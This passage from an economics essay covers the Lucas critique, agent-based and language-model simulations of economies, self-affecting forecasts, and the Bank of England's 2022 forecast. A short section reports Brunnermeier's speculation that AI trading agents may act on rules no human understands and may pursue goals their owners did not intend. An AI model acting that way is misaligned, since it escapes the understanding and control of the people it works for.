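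He also had to strengthen the estimated rules. The simulated economy is unstable if the central bank raises its rate by only 0.8 points for each point of inflation, so he increased this figure to 1.1 and the later one to 2.1. In *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, Lubik and Surico (2006) studied the weak response that he had excluded. With such a response, many different expectations about inflation can be self-fulfilling, and the economy fluctuates more. Standard tests assume that the random shocks are equally large before and after the policy change. Lubik and Surico found that the tests often miss a change in the equations when the shocks differ in size, and that the critique matters in both artificial and real data once the tests allow for this difference.

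In *Reflexivity of Anticipations in Economics and Political Economy*, Patomäki recounts that the British econometrician David Hendry replied to Lucas that institutions, politics, finance and technology often change abruptly, and that economists can build these breaks into their models. In 1971, for example, the British government removed direct controls on bank lending. Banks cut their margins to compete for customers and lent far more, and a previously stable relation between money, incomes and interest rates broke down. Patomäki attributes this mainly to the deregulation itself rather than to people's attempts to anticipate how the authorities would use the relation. This does not contradict Ericsson and Irons's result, because an economist who defines money differently or adds other variables may still find an equation that holds through such a period.

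*An Automatic Test for Super Exogeneity* (Hendry and Santos, 2008) looks mainly for shifts in averages, because changes that leave averages alone are hard to detect. A rise in average inflation from 2% to 4% would stand out, but a change in how sharply the central bank responds to inflation might not. When a model's rules fail, no one has cleanly separated the effect of people anticipating policy from the effect of everything else that changes. On the evidence so far, a model based on past data can be a reasonable guide to policy changes similar to those in its data. There is much less reason to trust it on a lasting change in average inflation or a policy that no government has tried.

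Many economists responded to Lucas by building models, including DSGE models, in which people look ahead. This helps only if the models describe those people correctly. Arturo Estrella and Jeffrey Fuhrer, two Federal Reserve economists, found that some of these models may be less stable when policy changes than better-fitting models based on past data.

### Do simple rules of thumb survive a change of policy?

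Agent-based modellers have a different response to the critique. The economist's line failed because it treated expected inflation as fixed. In an agent-based model, each household could have the rule "expect whatever inflation was last year". Because this rule stays the same even when the relation between inflation and unemployment shifts, the modeller would correctly predict that unemployment falls to 5% for a year and then returns to 6%, even if nothing like it had happened before.

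Basing policy on a model works as long as people keep following the same rules. Defenders of the approach argue that most people do, because the economy is too complicated for them to find better ones. The simulated economy of Dosi and colleagues supports their argument. It contains firms that make machines, firms that use the machines to make consumer goods, and banks that lend to firms. New inventions keep changing which firms do well. Each consumer-goods firm has to predict its sales before deciding how much to produce and whether to buy machines.

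In the basic version, every firm expects to sell as much as it did in the previous period. Dosi and colleagues then had firms correct their forecasts once they had enough data. Each firm estimated the correction using least squares, a standard statistical method, on between 5 and 40 past observations. The table compares these versions with one in which all firms strongly extrapolate the latest change in their sales. The results are averages over 50 runs.

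| How firms forecast their sales | Average squared error, compared with basic version | Unemployment | Annual growth in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last period | 1 | 4.7% | 3.0% |
| Strong extrapolation | 7.7 times | 11.0% | 2.9% |
| Least squares, once a firm has enough data | 7.5 times | 21.4% | 2.9% |

The firms that used least squares made errors about eight times as large as those of the young firms in the same economy, which still followed a simple rule. They also made the economy more erratic, so the young firms' forecasts got worse too. Firms with 40 observations made larger errors than firms with only a few, probably because much of the older data came from before an important invention. When firms could choose whichever method had recently worked better for them, the share using least squares fell from 79% to 31%.

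A firm in this economy would therefore be sensible to stick to a simple rule. But least squares is a weak substitute for the best possible forecast. It fits a straight line to a short record of a nonlinear economy, which Dosi and colleagues designed to be hard to learn about. In a version with fewer and smaller inventions, the firms using least squares did slightly better.

The experiment also compares different ways of forecasting while the government and central bank keep their own rules, so it does not test whether firms would change their forecasting rules if policy changed, which is what the critique is about. The results do make the critique more worrying for unemployment, which was more than four times as high when firms forecast differently. A modeller who assumes the old rules after firms have changed them could therefore be very wrong about unemployment. Growth hardly changed, so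 a prediction of long-run growth from this model would be much safer.

Lucas was criticising rules that modellers fit to past behaviour. Suppose a modeller finds that people expect inflation to be the same as last year's, and the government uses this to keep unemployment at 5% permanently by raising inflation two points every year, to 4%, 6%, 8% and so on. In the simulation, people underestimate inflation by two points every year and never notice. In a real economy, workers whose pay rises only by last year's inflation lose about 2% of its buying power each year. Before long, their unions will ask for last year's inflation plus two points. Expected inflation then equals actual inflation, and unemployment returns to 6%.

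The modeller could not have found the unions' new rule in data from decades when inflation stayed close to 2%, because no one needed it then. The modeller can include several rules in advance and let simulated people switch to whichever has worked best. Dosi and colleagues did this with five forecasting rules in another version of their model, and no single rule displaced the others. If one of the available rules extrapolates the latest change in inflation, simulated workers will eventually switch to it and the government's plan will fail in the simulation as well. But they can only switch to rules the modeller has thought of, and the modeller must still estimate how quickly they switch. Such a change can be hard to anticipate. For example, the Italian firms cut jobs when they expected higher inflation, but stopped doing so once the European Central Bank's interest rate was near its lower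 limit.

Agent-based models are therefore still subject to the critique, but they can make it easier to check how much a result depends on people keeping their old rule. The modeller can run the same policy twice, once with people who keep that rule and once with people who have worked out what the government is doing. In the example, unemployment is 5% in the first run and 6% in the second, so the whole benefit depends on people continuing to make the same mistake.

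Publishing the simulation would make such a plan fail sooner. A union economist who read it would see that the plan works only while wages lag behind prices, and would advise members to ask for higher wages. Deposit insurance doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on people being mistaken. Depositors who understand it have less reason to run, so publishing a simulation of how it works may make it more effective.

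## How well do simulated economies forecast, and can they include their own readers?

Readers can ruin a forecast only if it would otherwise have been fairly good, and until recently agent-based models produced few good forecasts. Economists used these models mainly to reproduce general features of an economy, such as booms, crashes and unequal wealth. Critics also objected that the models had so many adjustable numbers that a modeller could make them fit almost any data.

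### A simulated Austria

Poledna, Miess and colleagues (2023), in *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model*, tried to answer both complaints with a simulation of Austria that has an agent for each of the country's roughly 8.8 million people and more than half a million businesses. The modellers took most of the numbers, such as tax rates and the amount of each product that each industry buys, directly from official statistics, which left them little room to adjust the model to fit the data.

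In every simulated quarter, the agents first forecast growth and inflation from past data. Firms then decide how much to produce, what to charge and how many people to hire. Customers choose sellers partly at random, but are more likely to choose large firms and those with low prices. The model's forecast is the average of 500 runs.

Poledna and colleagues started the simulation in each of 39 quarters between early 2010 and late 2019, ran it up to three years ahead and compared the results with what happened. They did the same with a DSGE model and several statistical models. The table shows the typical error in the predicted level of output, calculated from their reported figures.

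| Model | One quarter ahead | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-based model | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| DSGE model | 0.5% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| One equation, using only past growth | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.9% |
| Eight linked variables | 0.5% | 1.8% | 5.8% |
| Eight linked variables with long-run relations between them | 0.4% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

A model with millions of agents predicted output about as well as a single equation did. The most accurate model in the table has no simulated people. Even the large differences in accuracy at three years could be due to chance, because a decade contains only three separate three-year periods. The decade also had no deep recession, so the test provides little evidence about how well the models forecast crises, which agent-based modellers most hope to predict.

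The test was easier than real forecasting in that the modellers used revised data, and tables of trade between industries that Austrian statisticians publish four or five years late. Like every test on past data, it also tested private forecasts, since no Austrian firm in 2012 could have read a forecast for 2013 from a simulation built years later.

In another test, Poledna and colleagues gave the simulation the actual future figures for exports, imports and government consumption. Its three-year error fell from 3.0% to about 1.3%. Much of the original error therefore seems to have come from foreign trade and government decisions, which the model isn't built to explain. The test slightly favors the model, though, because imports partly reflect how much Austrians themselves decided to spend.

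The simulation's detail is more useful for questions that one equation can't answer, such as which industries will shrink. Its record on these questions is mixed. Its error for construction one quarter ahead was 24% smaller than a statistical model's, but its error for real estate three years ahead was almost four times as large.

*Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) reports better results. Its model adds housing markets, more varied households and more detailed lending to the Austrian design, and covers all 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The model beat both the Austrian design and a one-equation forecast by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. Using many countries is a sensible way to address the shortage of data, but their recessions often coincide, so the 38 countries provide less than 38 times as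 much evidence as one.

### Britain in the spring of 2020

In May 2020, during the first COVID-19 lockdown, Anton Pichler, Doyne Farmer and three colleagues published a forecast of how far the lockdown would reduce British output. It is the best-known success of this kind of modelling. Their model is simpler than the Austrian one because it treats each industry as a single unit.

The modellers first estimated how many people in each industry could neither work from home nor keep going to work as essential staff, and how much less customers would buy. The model then simulated, day by day, how the shortages spread from one industry to the next. For this, the modellers needed to know which supplies each industry can't do without, so they used a survey in which industry analysts rated each input. A steelworks, for example, stops without iron ore but can run for months without management consultants.

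They predicted that output in the second quarter of 2020 would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The official figure was 22.1%. The median forecast from a group of institutions and financial firms was a fall of 16.6%, and the Bank of England had published a scenario with a fall of about 30%.

This forecast covered one quarter in one country, and a total can be accurate partly because errors for different industries cancel out. The forecast was public, but its readers had unusually little power to change the outcome. Restaurant owners, for example, could not reopen because the law kept restaurants closed. In an ordinary year, people who read a forecast of investment have more freedom to act on it.

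### What central banks use them for

The Bank of Canada has gone furthest in using an agent-based model for the whole economy. *CANVAS* (2022) reports that the Bank's simulation of Canadian households and firms produces forecasts competitive with those of standard models. The simulated firms set prices by rules based on surveys and laboratory experiments. The Bank still relies mainly on two older models for its projections and uses the simulation alongside them.

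Borsos, Carro and colleagues (2025) say in *Agent-based modeling at central banks* that the Bank of Canada was the first central bank to give agent-based models a formal place in its modelling strategy. The bank classes them as specialty models, for possibilities too complex to include in its main model. One of them, CANVAS, was particularly informative during the lockdowns and the supply shortages that followed.

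Most of the other uses that Borsos and colleagues found have little to do with forecasting growth. Hungary's central bank has used a simulated housing market to study limits on mortgage size. The Bank of England used another to examine the risks from landlords who borrow to buy homes. The European Central Bank has used networks of simulated banks to trace how one bank's losses spread to others. In all three cases, the central bank mainly wants to know what effect a rule or shock would have.

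The survey counts many network models as agent-based. Most of its authors work at central banks that use such models, so its favourable verdict is not entirely independent. For their main forecasts, central banks still mostly choose models that combine some economic theory with equations fitted to past data. They rarely use models with many different kinds of household or firm for this purpose, according to headlines on Central Banking's *Dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE)* page.

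### Half a billion households and nine groups

Modellers have recently begun using language models to decide what simulated people do, instead of writing a rule for every situation. The largest such population comes from the University of Hong Kong, where Li, Wang and colleagues (*S2-MAS*, 2026) created 500 million simulated households from survey data, each with 36 characteristics such as income, debt and education. They then trained language models to choose among listed options for a household.

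The first test was to predict how real people had answered survey questions about their finances. The main model, which is small, was right 74.6% of the time, compared with 71.8% for always guessing the most common answer to each question. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training on such surveys, got 69.3% on a sample of the same answers. The small model's advantage over guessing was larger on a score that gives rare answers the same weight as common ones.

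The second test was closer to economic forecasting. In October 2018 China cut its tax on wages, and Li and colleagues used several models to predict the spending of 1,060 urban households that year. Two thirds of each prediction was the household's earlier spending, and the model supplied the rest month by month. The best model's average error was 2.1% smaller than the error from assuming that every household would spend the same as before. But its predictions were 20% too low on average, so adding them up for a whole country would have produced a forecast of a depression.

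The models also disagreed about the effect of the tax cut, which was worth about 221 yuan per household over the rest of the year. The most accurate forecaster predicted that the cut would make households spend 904 yuan less, which is hard to believe. A smaller model predicted that they would spend 503 yuan more. A finance ministry comparing two tax policies could therefore get the direction of the effect on spending wrong by choosing the model with the better forecasting record. Li and colleagues have not shown that the data used to develop the models excluded the 1,060 households, so even the small gain in accuracy is uncertain.

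In a separate set of scenarios, the language of the question made a great difference, even though the model and the financial details were the same. When households wanted to make a bigger purchase and could borrow more to pay for it, their average spending rose by 17,148 yuan if the question was in English and by 1,194 yuan if it was in Chinese.

Li and colleagues ran their largest experiment, a choice about borrowing for a big purchase, on 12 million of the households. Each household had its own accounts, but its spending never became anyone else's income. This makes the experiment closer to a very large survey than to an economy, because one household's decision to save couldn't cause another to lose wages.

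In *World 2030*, published in Strange Loop Canon in November 2026, the writer Rohit Krishnan simulated interactions instead, but among only nine groups, including AI companies, large employers, banks, workers and the Federal Reserve. Every six months from late 2026 to 2030, each group chooses its moves without seeing the others'. A referee then works out the result from fixed rules, such as how long a power station takes to build.

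Krishnan ran the simulation three times: once without a shock, once with a breakthrough in checking computer code automatically, and once with a credit crisis. Entry-level office hiring in the United States fell by about 40% in all three. Technology shares ended 22% below their starting level in the first run, 9% above it in the second and 15% below it in the third.

Krishnan reports no test against past data. Results that are the same in all three runs could be robust, or they could follow from what the runs have in common. For example, cheap digital goods barely reduce inflation in any of the runs, but the referee's rules give these goods only 5% of the price index. In the run without a shock, they get 3.6% cheaper in 2030 while everything else gets 2.93% more expensive, so inflation is 0.95 × 2.93 − 0.05 × 3.6 = 2.6%. If digital prices fell by 10% instead, inflation would still be about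 2.3%. The small effect comes mostly from the 5% weight, which Krishnan chose before the first turn.

None of the nine groups can read *World 2030*. A student who sees a forecast that office hiring will fall by 40% might train as an electrician, and a university might close a course. To allow for this, a modeller would have to let the simulated students see the result.

### Showing a simulation its own forecast

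A modeller can add readers to almost any agent-based model in five steps:

1. Run the simulation many times with no published forecast, and average the results. This is the private forecast.
2. Decide what share of the households and firms will see the forecast, and how far each of them will move its own expectations towards it.
3. Go back to the same starting point, give those agents the forecast, and run the simulation again.
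4. Compare the new average outcome with the forecast the agents saw. If the two agree closely enough, publish that forecast. Otherwise, show the agents the new outcome and repeat step 3.
5. If the gap has not closed after a set number of rounds, stop and report that the method has failed.

Suppose firms expect 2% growth, and the simulation shows only 1% if they see no forecast. When firms' average expectation drops by one point, they cut back and growth drops by 0.6 points. If the modeller shows the 1% forecast to half the firms and they believe it, the average expectation falls to 1.5% and growth falls to 0.7%. Showing the same firms 0.7% instead gives growth of 0.61%. The next two rounds give 0.58% and 0.57%, after which the result hardly changes, so the forecast to publish is about 0.57%.

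The answer depends heavily on how many firms read the forecast:

| Share of firms that read and believe the forecast | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0% |
| A quarter | 0.8% |
| Half | 0.6% |
| All | −0.5% |

If everyone reads the forecast, only a forecast of recession comes true. But these firms probably react far more strongly than real ones. With the slope of about 0.1 estimated earlier for normal times, the modeller would only have to change the forecast from 1% to 0.9%.

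This is much faster than learning from real published forecasts, because the modeller can repeat the same year as often as needed. If chance events typically change growth by two points from one run to the next, the average of 400 runs is accurate to about a tenth of a point.

The modeller can also skip the rounds and trace out the whole response function R by showing the agents a forecast of −3%, then −2%, then −1% and so on, and plotting the average outcome for each. The plot takes longer to make, but it reveals cases that the rounds can miss. If two forecasts would come true, the rounds lead to at most one of them, and the modeller may never learn about the other. If the outcomes jump past the line where forecast and outcome are equal, the plot shows that no forecast would come true.

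The result is only as good as the simulated readers, and the Austrian model shows how this could go wrong. Its firms plan production around the growth they expect, and Poledna and colleagues note that these expectations are nearly self-fulfilling as long as firms have enough workers, machines and credit. If every firm in the model believed a forecast of 3% growth, output would probably grow by about 3%, and a forecast of 1% would also roughly come true. The modeller could then hardly use the model to decide which of the two to publish.

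The model can still forecast well despite this. Its firms normally expect growth close to what past data suggest, so the 2010–2019 test did not show how they would respond to a surprising announcement. Before adding readers, a modeller would need to check the simulated firms' response against experiments that show growth forecasts to real firms. The experiments described earlier did not do this.

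### A bar in Santa Fe

In 1994, the economist W. Brian Arthur described a case where no amount of rerunning will help. El Farol is a bar in Santa Fe that had live music on Thursdays. In Arthur's version, 100 people each decide whether to go, and they cannot ask each other's plans. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come and unpleasant otherwise.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a forecast of the attendance and everyone believes it. All 100 people go if the forecast is below 60, and nobody goes if it is 60 or more, so no forecast is even close. The outcome jumps, as it did with the government spending law, but here it jumps only because 100 people with the same tastes act on the same number.

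Arthur then let people disagree. In his simulation, each person had several ways of predicting attendance, such as last week's number, the average of the last four weeks, or 100 minus last week's number. Each person used whichever had been most accurate lately. Attendance soon began to fluctuate around 60. At any time, about 60 people expected a quiet evening and went, while about 40 expected a crowd and stayed at home.

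Nobody planned this division. If too many people used methods that predicted a quiet evening, the bar filled up, and some of them switched methods because theirs had been wrong. If everyone had used the same method, it would have failed every week. For example, if everyone had expected last week's attendance to repeat, a week with 40 people would have been followed by one with all 100, then one with nobody, then one with 100 again.

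When people's beliefs about attendance vary, the bar fills reasonably well, but only on average. It is still too full on many Thursdays, and the average of 60 doesn't help anyone decide whether to go on a particular one. A trusted public forecast would do worse, because it would leave the bar either packed or empty.

A public forecast of the bar's attendance can work if few enough people read it. Suppose 20 people read the newspaper and the other 80 decide for themselves. If 30 of the 80 are going, a forecast of 50 comes true, because all 20 readers go and the bar stays pleasant. If 65 are going, a forecast of 65 comes true, because the readers stay at home. The forecast fails only when between 40 and 59 of the others are going, since the readers then determine whether the bar is too full, but it always fails if all 100 people read it.

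A public forecast can also come true if people's tastes vary. Suppose one person dislikes even a nearly empty bar, another doesn't mind 99 other people, and the rest are spread evenly between them. A forecast of 50 then draws the 50 people who can tolerate that many. But a modeller who started the rounds with a forecast of 60 would never reach 50. A forecast of 60 draws 40 people and a forecast of 40 draws 60, so the rounds would alternate between the two forever. The modeller could see the answer immediately by plotting R.

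The El Farol problem is a fair model of decisions in which people do better by avoiding the crowd, such as choosing a profession or building a shipyard. If every shipbuilder used the same simulation, they might all build in one year and all hold back in the next. Several competing forecasts would be safer for such decisions, even if each was a little less accurate.

### Which models already include readers?

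The Austrian model and the model of Britain's lockdown leave readers out, because their agents never see the simulation's result. Most DSGE models also leave out the effect of publication, but they do so by assuming that everyone already forecasts as well as the model.

Economists have nonetheless used a procedure very similar to the five steps for decades. In 1983 Ray Fair and John Taylor published a way to solve models in which people look ahead. The economist guesses what people expect over the coming years, runs the model, replaces the guess with the result and repeats until the two match. Users of the Federal Reserve's FRB/US model can choose who looks ahead in this way: only financial investors, investors and the people who set wages and prices, or everyone. The rest base their expectations on a small statistical model.

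This is close to showing the result to some of the agents. The main difference is that the chosen groups believe the result completely, while real readers believe a forecast only partly and soon forget it. Economists also use the method mainly to compare policies, so they rarely ask how the outcome would differ if nobody had published anything.

Some simulated people read announcements. In a 2015 agent-based model by the economist Isabelle Salle, people can use the central bank's announced inflation target when they form their expectations. In *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025), language models play workers who see a tax schedule and decide how much to work. Another language model then revises the taxes based on the results, and the workers respond again. The feedback runs in both directions, but the workers respond to a policy instead of a forecast. In the laboratory economies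 described earlier, real students read the computer's projections, but its method of projection stayed the same, so it did not search for a projection that would come true.

Li and colleagues came close to testing language models as readers. For 64 of their Chinese households, they added a note on how spending had later changed among households that gained more or less from the tax cut. The note changed the smaller model's spending decisions in 57 of 128 comparisons, and the best forecaster's in 38.

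Those numbers need a comparison, because language models can change their answers for trivial reasons. Merely labelling the policy with its historical date had already changed 42 of the smaller model's decisions and 16 of the other's. Reversing the statistics in the note, so that it gave the opposite message, changed only 32 and 7. Much of the reaction to the note therefore seems to have little to do with its message. Li and colleagues also stopped after one round, without recalculating the outcome from the new decisions and showing it to the households again.

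### When the readers are AI agents

All of these methods require someone to describe how readers react. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance* (2026), the Princeton economist Markus Brunnermeier argues that describing those reactions may become impossible in financial markets. He wrote the paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual meeting of central bankers at Jackson Hole.

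Economists have long studied asymmetric information, where one side of a deal knows something the other doesn't. The seller of a used car may know that its brakes are worn, which the buyer would understand if told. Brunnermeier writes about a different problem, which he calls asymmetric understanding. An AI agent that trades for a fund may follow a rule that no person can express in human concepts, so an honest explanation would not help. Yet the agent can learn how people think and respond, partly because people have written so much about it.

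Central banks would then be at a disadvantage. Suppose a bank tends to word its statements slightly more cautiously two meetings before it cuts interest rates. An AI trader that has studied every past statement might notice this before the bank's own staff do. But the bank could not predict how the trader would respond to its next statement. It would also learn less from market prices, because it could not tell what beliefs they reflected.

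Brunnermeier recommends simpler and more robust rules for central banks, along with separate markets as a fallback if AI trading went wrong. He also thinks deliberate vagueness would stop working because an AI agent could see through it, and only real randomness would remain unpredictable. In this scenario, central banks would say less about their thinking. Lucas had recommended nearly the opposite, because people who understand a policy are easier to predict. Lucas's argument assumes that policymakers can work out how an informed public will behave, which Brunnermeier doubts.

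Brunnermeier calls the argument speculative and says that AI's advantages for finance probably outweigh these risks. He does not measure how well AI agents interpret central banks. Some agents are built on language models, which learned about the world from human writing. Others are trading programs that learn by trial and error to maximise a specific goal, and he thinks these are more likely to pursue something their owners did not intend.

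A central bank can also show a commercial language model one draft statement, then show it another with no memory of the first, and so estimate the model's response before publishing anything. It can't do this with human readers such as fund managers, who would remember the first draft. Researchers have begun to work on this. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Economic Simulations with AI* page describes work by Sophia Kazinnik, who uses language models to study how central banks communicate and what markets expect, and checks the results against real data and expert judgment.

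Such a test would be least reliable for the traders who matter most, such as large funds. A large fund may train its own model on private data and give it instructions the bank has never seen. The fund can also reverse the experiment by having a language model play the central bank and testing which market movements lead it to change its decision.

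## Do forecasts that state their conditions avoid the problem?

During an epidemic, forecasters publish the chance that many people will fall ill next month. If the chance is above 50%, the government orders people to keep their distance from one another, and few fall ill. Otherwise, the government does nothing, and many fall ill. The forecasters therefore have no accurate number to publish.

Philip Boeken, Onno Zoeter and Joris Mooij use this example in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Their solution is a conditional forecast, which gives the outcome under each policy without predicting which policy the government will choose. Here, the forecast is many cases without distancing and few with it. After reading this, the government orders distancing, and few people fall ill. Both predictions are correct because publishing them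 affected only the government's choice.

The same method works for the law that requires a government to spend more whenever the official forecast shows negative growth. The forecasters could publish two figures, growth of 1% with the extra spending and −0.5% without it. If the law tied the spending to the second figure, the government would spend, the economy would grow by 1%, and both figures would be right.

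Forecasters can sometimes avoid the problem without stating conditions by forecasting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues mention a study of COVID-19 forecasts in Germany and Poland that used horizons too short for new restrictions to have much effect on the number of cases.

### What has to be true of the condition

A conditional forecast avoids the problem when it affects the outcome only through the stated condition and nothing else influences both the condition and the outcome. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the forecast can also affect the outcome through another route, people could react in a way that makes every conditional forecast wrong. People might not react like that in practice, but the forecaster can't rule it out.

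In the epidemic, people who read "many cases without distancing" might be frightened into staying at home, whatever the government does. There would then be few cases even if the government ordered no distancing, and that half of the forecast would be wrong.

The requirement that nothing else affMect both distancing and the number of cases is easier to miss. Suppose ministers also see hospital reports that the forecasters do not. After a reassuring forecast, they order distancing only if hospitals are already filling up, so many people fall ill despite the order. After an alarming forecast, they order it even if hospitals are quiet, and few people fall ill. The number of cases when distancing is ordered therefore still depends on the forecast.

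A central bank's forecast of growth at different interest rates meets neither requirement fully. Suppose the bank publishes a forecast of 0% growth if it keeps its rate at 3% and −1% if it raises the rate to 5%. If both figures are worse than firms expected, firms may cut investment whichever rate the bank chooses. Lenders may decide that a rise to 5% has become more likely and charge more for mortgages the same week, even if the bank never raises its rate.

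The error may be small. If both figures are one point below what people expected, growth would be a tenth of a point lower in each case, at −0.1% and −1.1%, based on the slope of about 0.1 estimated earlier for normal times. The two would still differ by one point, so the comparison would remain correct even though both forecasts would be slightly off.

The bank could also add more conditions, such as forecasting growth for an interest rate of 5%, mortgage rates of 6%, a stable pound and unchanged business confidence. Each added condition leaves readers fewer ways to make the forecast wrong by acting on it, but also makes it less likely that all the conditions will be met.

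Central banks have more trouble with the other requirement, because they tend to raise interest rates when inflation is already rising. Someone who looked up what followed past increases could conclude that higher rates cause higher inflation. The Bank of England's November *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) describes how researchers try to avoid this mistake by looking for changes in rates that were not responses to the economy. Some of the studies it reviews find that a change in rates has its largest effect on inflation after about nine months, while others find that this takes as long as four years.

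### A better score for a false forecast

Stating a forecast's conditions does not remove the incentive to publish a false forecast that scores well. In an economic version of an example that Boeken and colleagues adapted from earlier work, a finance minister wants a recovery and will choose whichever of two policies an adviser rates more likely to produce one. The true chance of a recovery is 50% with a tax cut and 25% with public works. The adviser's pay depends on the forecast's squared error.

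An honest adviser reports a 50% chance of recovery with the tax cut and 25% with public works. The minister chooses the tax cut, and the adviser's expected squared error is 0.25. A dishonest adviser reports 20% for the tax cut and 25% for public works. The minister chooses public works, the forecast of 25% is correct, and the expected squared error is about 0.19. The dishonest adviser earns more, but the country's chance of recovery is halved. Nobody finds out that the 20% figure was false, because the tax cut is never tried.

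Boeken and colleagues also prove that under almost any ordinary accuracy score, a forecaster can in some cases get the best score by giving a false figure, even for the policy the government then chooses.

One remedy is to reward the adviser mainly for the result. Suppose the adviser gets one point if there is a recovery, plus 0.2 × (1 − squared error). The adviser then earns 0.65 points on average by being honest and 0.41 by giving the false forecast. This works as long as the maximum bonus for accuracy, 0.2, is smaller than the difference between the two policies' chances of success, 0.25. But the adviser would earn just as much by reporting 10% or 40% for public works, because the minister would choose the tax cut either way.

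Huw Pill, the Bank of England's chief economist, writes in the foreword to its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) that people should judge the Bank's policymakers by whether they set good policy to meet the inflation target, and that forecasts are a means to that end.

Another remedy is to stop rewarding advisers for choosing an easy question. If the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected squared error is

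(p − f)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is the adviser's mistake. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which is 0.25 for the tax cut and about 0.19 for public works however good the adviser is. An adviser paid only on the first part gains nothing by steering the minister towards the more predictable policy. But whoever pays the adviser has to estimate p, and Boeken and colleagues' method needs at least two outcomes for each policy after the same forecast. A lender with thousands of customers can arrange that, but a finance minister gets only one outcome.

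The third remedy, which Boeken and colleagues take from a 2011 paper by Yiling Chen and others, is to choose among the policies partly at random and give more weight to forecasts about the rarely chosen ones. If the minister chose public works one time in a hundred, the forecast for public works would count a hundred times as much when she did, so forecasters would no longer gain by lying about it. An online shop can set its prices this way, but few voters would accept taxes chosen partly at random.

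An organisation that can try every option often enough benefits a good deal from conditional forecasts. Boeken and colleagues prove that if the condition meets their requirements, a model becomes correct after only one round of retraining, given unlimited data. The models described earlier, which predict without conditions, may need many rounds or never settle.

### The policy nobody chose

Once the minister has chosen public works, no data from that year can show what the tax cut would have done. The minister could look at countries that cut taxes, but they may have done so because their economies were in a different state. A simulation can run both policies from the same starting point, but this shows only how the simulated economy responds to a tax cut, not whether the real one would have responded the same way.

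Even the forecast for the chosen policy is hard to check, because the conditions never come true exactly. The Bank of England's economists therefore put the actual conditions into a model afterwards and see how much of the error disappears. In August 2021, the Bank forecast that inflation would return gradually to 2% by the end of 2023. In the last quarter of 2022, inflation averaged 10.8%, 8.2 points above the forecast for that quarter. According to the Bank, replacing the assumed energy prices with the actual ones removes about half of that gap.

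This check is sensible, but it partly relies on hindsight because the Bank used a newer model, which its economists had improved after seeing how energy prices affected inflation in 2022.

### The longest recession for a century

On 3 November 2022, the Bank of England raised its interest rate to 3% and published a forecast of a very long recession. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (2022) showed output falling by about 1.5% in 2023 and 1% in 2024, and unemployment rising from 3.5% to almost 6.5%.

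The forecast assumed that the Bank would follow the path of interest rates that markets expected. This is the Bank's usual practice, but financial markets had been in turmoil since the government announced large tax cuts in September. In August, investors had expected rates to peak at about 3% (Bank of England, 2022). The November forecast used average market prices from seven working days in October, which implied a peak of about 5.25% in the third quarter of 2023.

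The Bank's policymakers wrote that rates might have to rise further, but to a peak "lower than priced into financial markets". Deputy governor Ben Broadbent also said that rates would probably not have to reach 5.25%, according to MNI's financial news report *Further Hikes Likely, Market Peak Overblown*. The Bank's main forecast was therefore conditional on a higher peak in rates than its own policymakers expected.

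News reports often left out the condition. The CBI's *Monetary policy authorities struggle to land complex messages*, a commentary from a British employers' group, describes widespread reports that the Bank was forecasting the longest recession since the 1920s, and complains that the Bank did not really expect this. Some journalists did include the condition. Bloomberg's *BOE Hikes by 75 Basis Points But Rejects Market Rate Path* (2022) presented the two-year recession as a warning of what would happen if the Bank followed the market's rate path.

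The headlines were partly fair. The Bank also published a forecast that assumed rates would stay at 3%, and in that version output was still falling at the end of 2023, though the recession was much shallower.

Readers had to infer the interest rates the Bank expected from these two forecasts. At the Bank of England's press conference (2022), Chris Giles of the *Financial Times* asked whether rates were likely to stay close to 3%, since that forecast brought inflation closer to the 2% target. The Bank's most likely figure for inflation two years ahead was 1.4% on the market path and 2.2% with rates at 3%. By simple proportion, inflation of 2% would need a path a quarter of the way from the constant rate to the market path, with a peak of about 3.6%. But the Bank also thought inflation was more likely to exceed these figures than to fall short, so its average forecast with rates at 3% was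 half a point higher, at 2.7%. If the same half point applied to the market path, the calculation gives a peak of about 5%, and a range from 3.6% to 5% would not have helped a family much in choosing a mortgage.

The condition also depended on readers. Investors set the market path by guessing what the Bank would do. The Bank based its forecast on their guess, then told them it was too high. If they had believed the Bank and revised their guess, the forecast's main assumption would have been out of date the same afternoon.

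### What happened to output and inflation

In August 2023 the Bank raised its rate to 5.25% after all. At the end of 2024 the rate was 4.75%, almost exactly what the market path had implied, so one of the forecast's main conditions held for two years.

| | Forecast on the market path | Forecast with rates at 3% | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest interest rate | about 5.25% | 3% | 5.25% |
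| Inflation at the end of 2024 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Inflation at the end of 2025 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 3.4% |

The long recession did not happen. Output grew slightly in 2023 and by about 1% in 2024. Inflation was closer to the forecast that assumed interest rates of 3%, although the Bank had raised them well above that. A forecast whose condition was false can therefore look better than another.

Some of the Bank of England's other assumptions were wrong. Wholesale energy prices fell faster than it had assumed, which helps to explain why output was better than forecast. But cheaper energy should also have reduced inflation, which was higher than forecast. The Bank found that its assumptions about factors such as energy prices and interest rates explain little of the errors in its two-year-ahead inflation forecasts since mid-2021. It attributes much of the unexpected inflation to workers winning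 higher pay after prices had risen, and firms passing on the cost. It also found that higher interest rates had affected the economy faster but less strongly than in its models.

Readers' reactions probably account for little of the error in output. If the headlines frightened firms and families into spending less, output should have been lower than the forecast, but it was higher.

The Bank's method can also produce a misleading forecast when something else drives both interest rates and growth. Suppose investors expect a tax cut that the government has not yet announced. They expect the extra spending to push up inflation and interest rates, so the market path rises. The Bank puts the higher rates into its model but leaves out the tax cut, because it assumes only announced policies. The forecast is then too gloomy, because it includes the harm from higher rates but not the boost from lower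 taxes. The Bank acknowledges this problem in its evaluation.

### Bernanke's review

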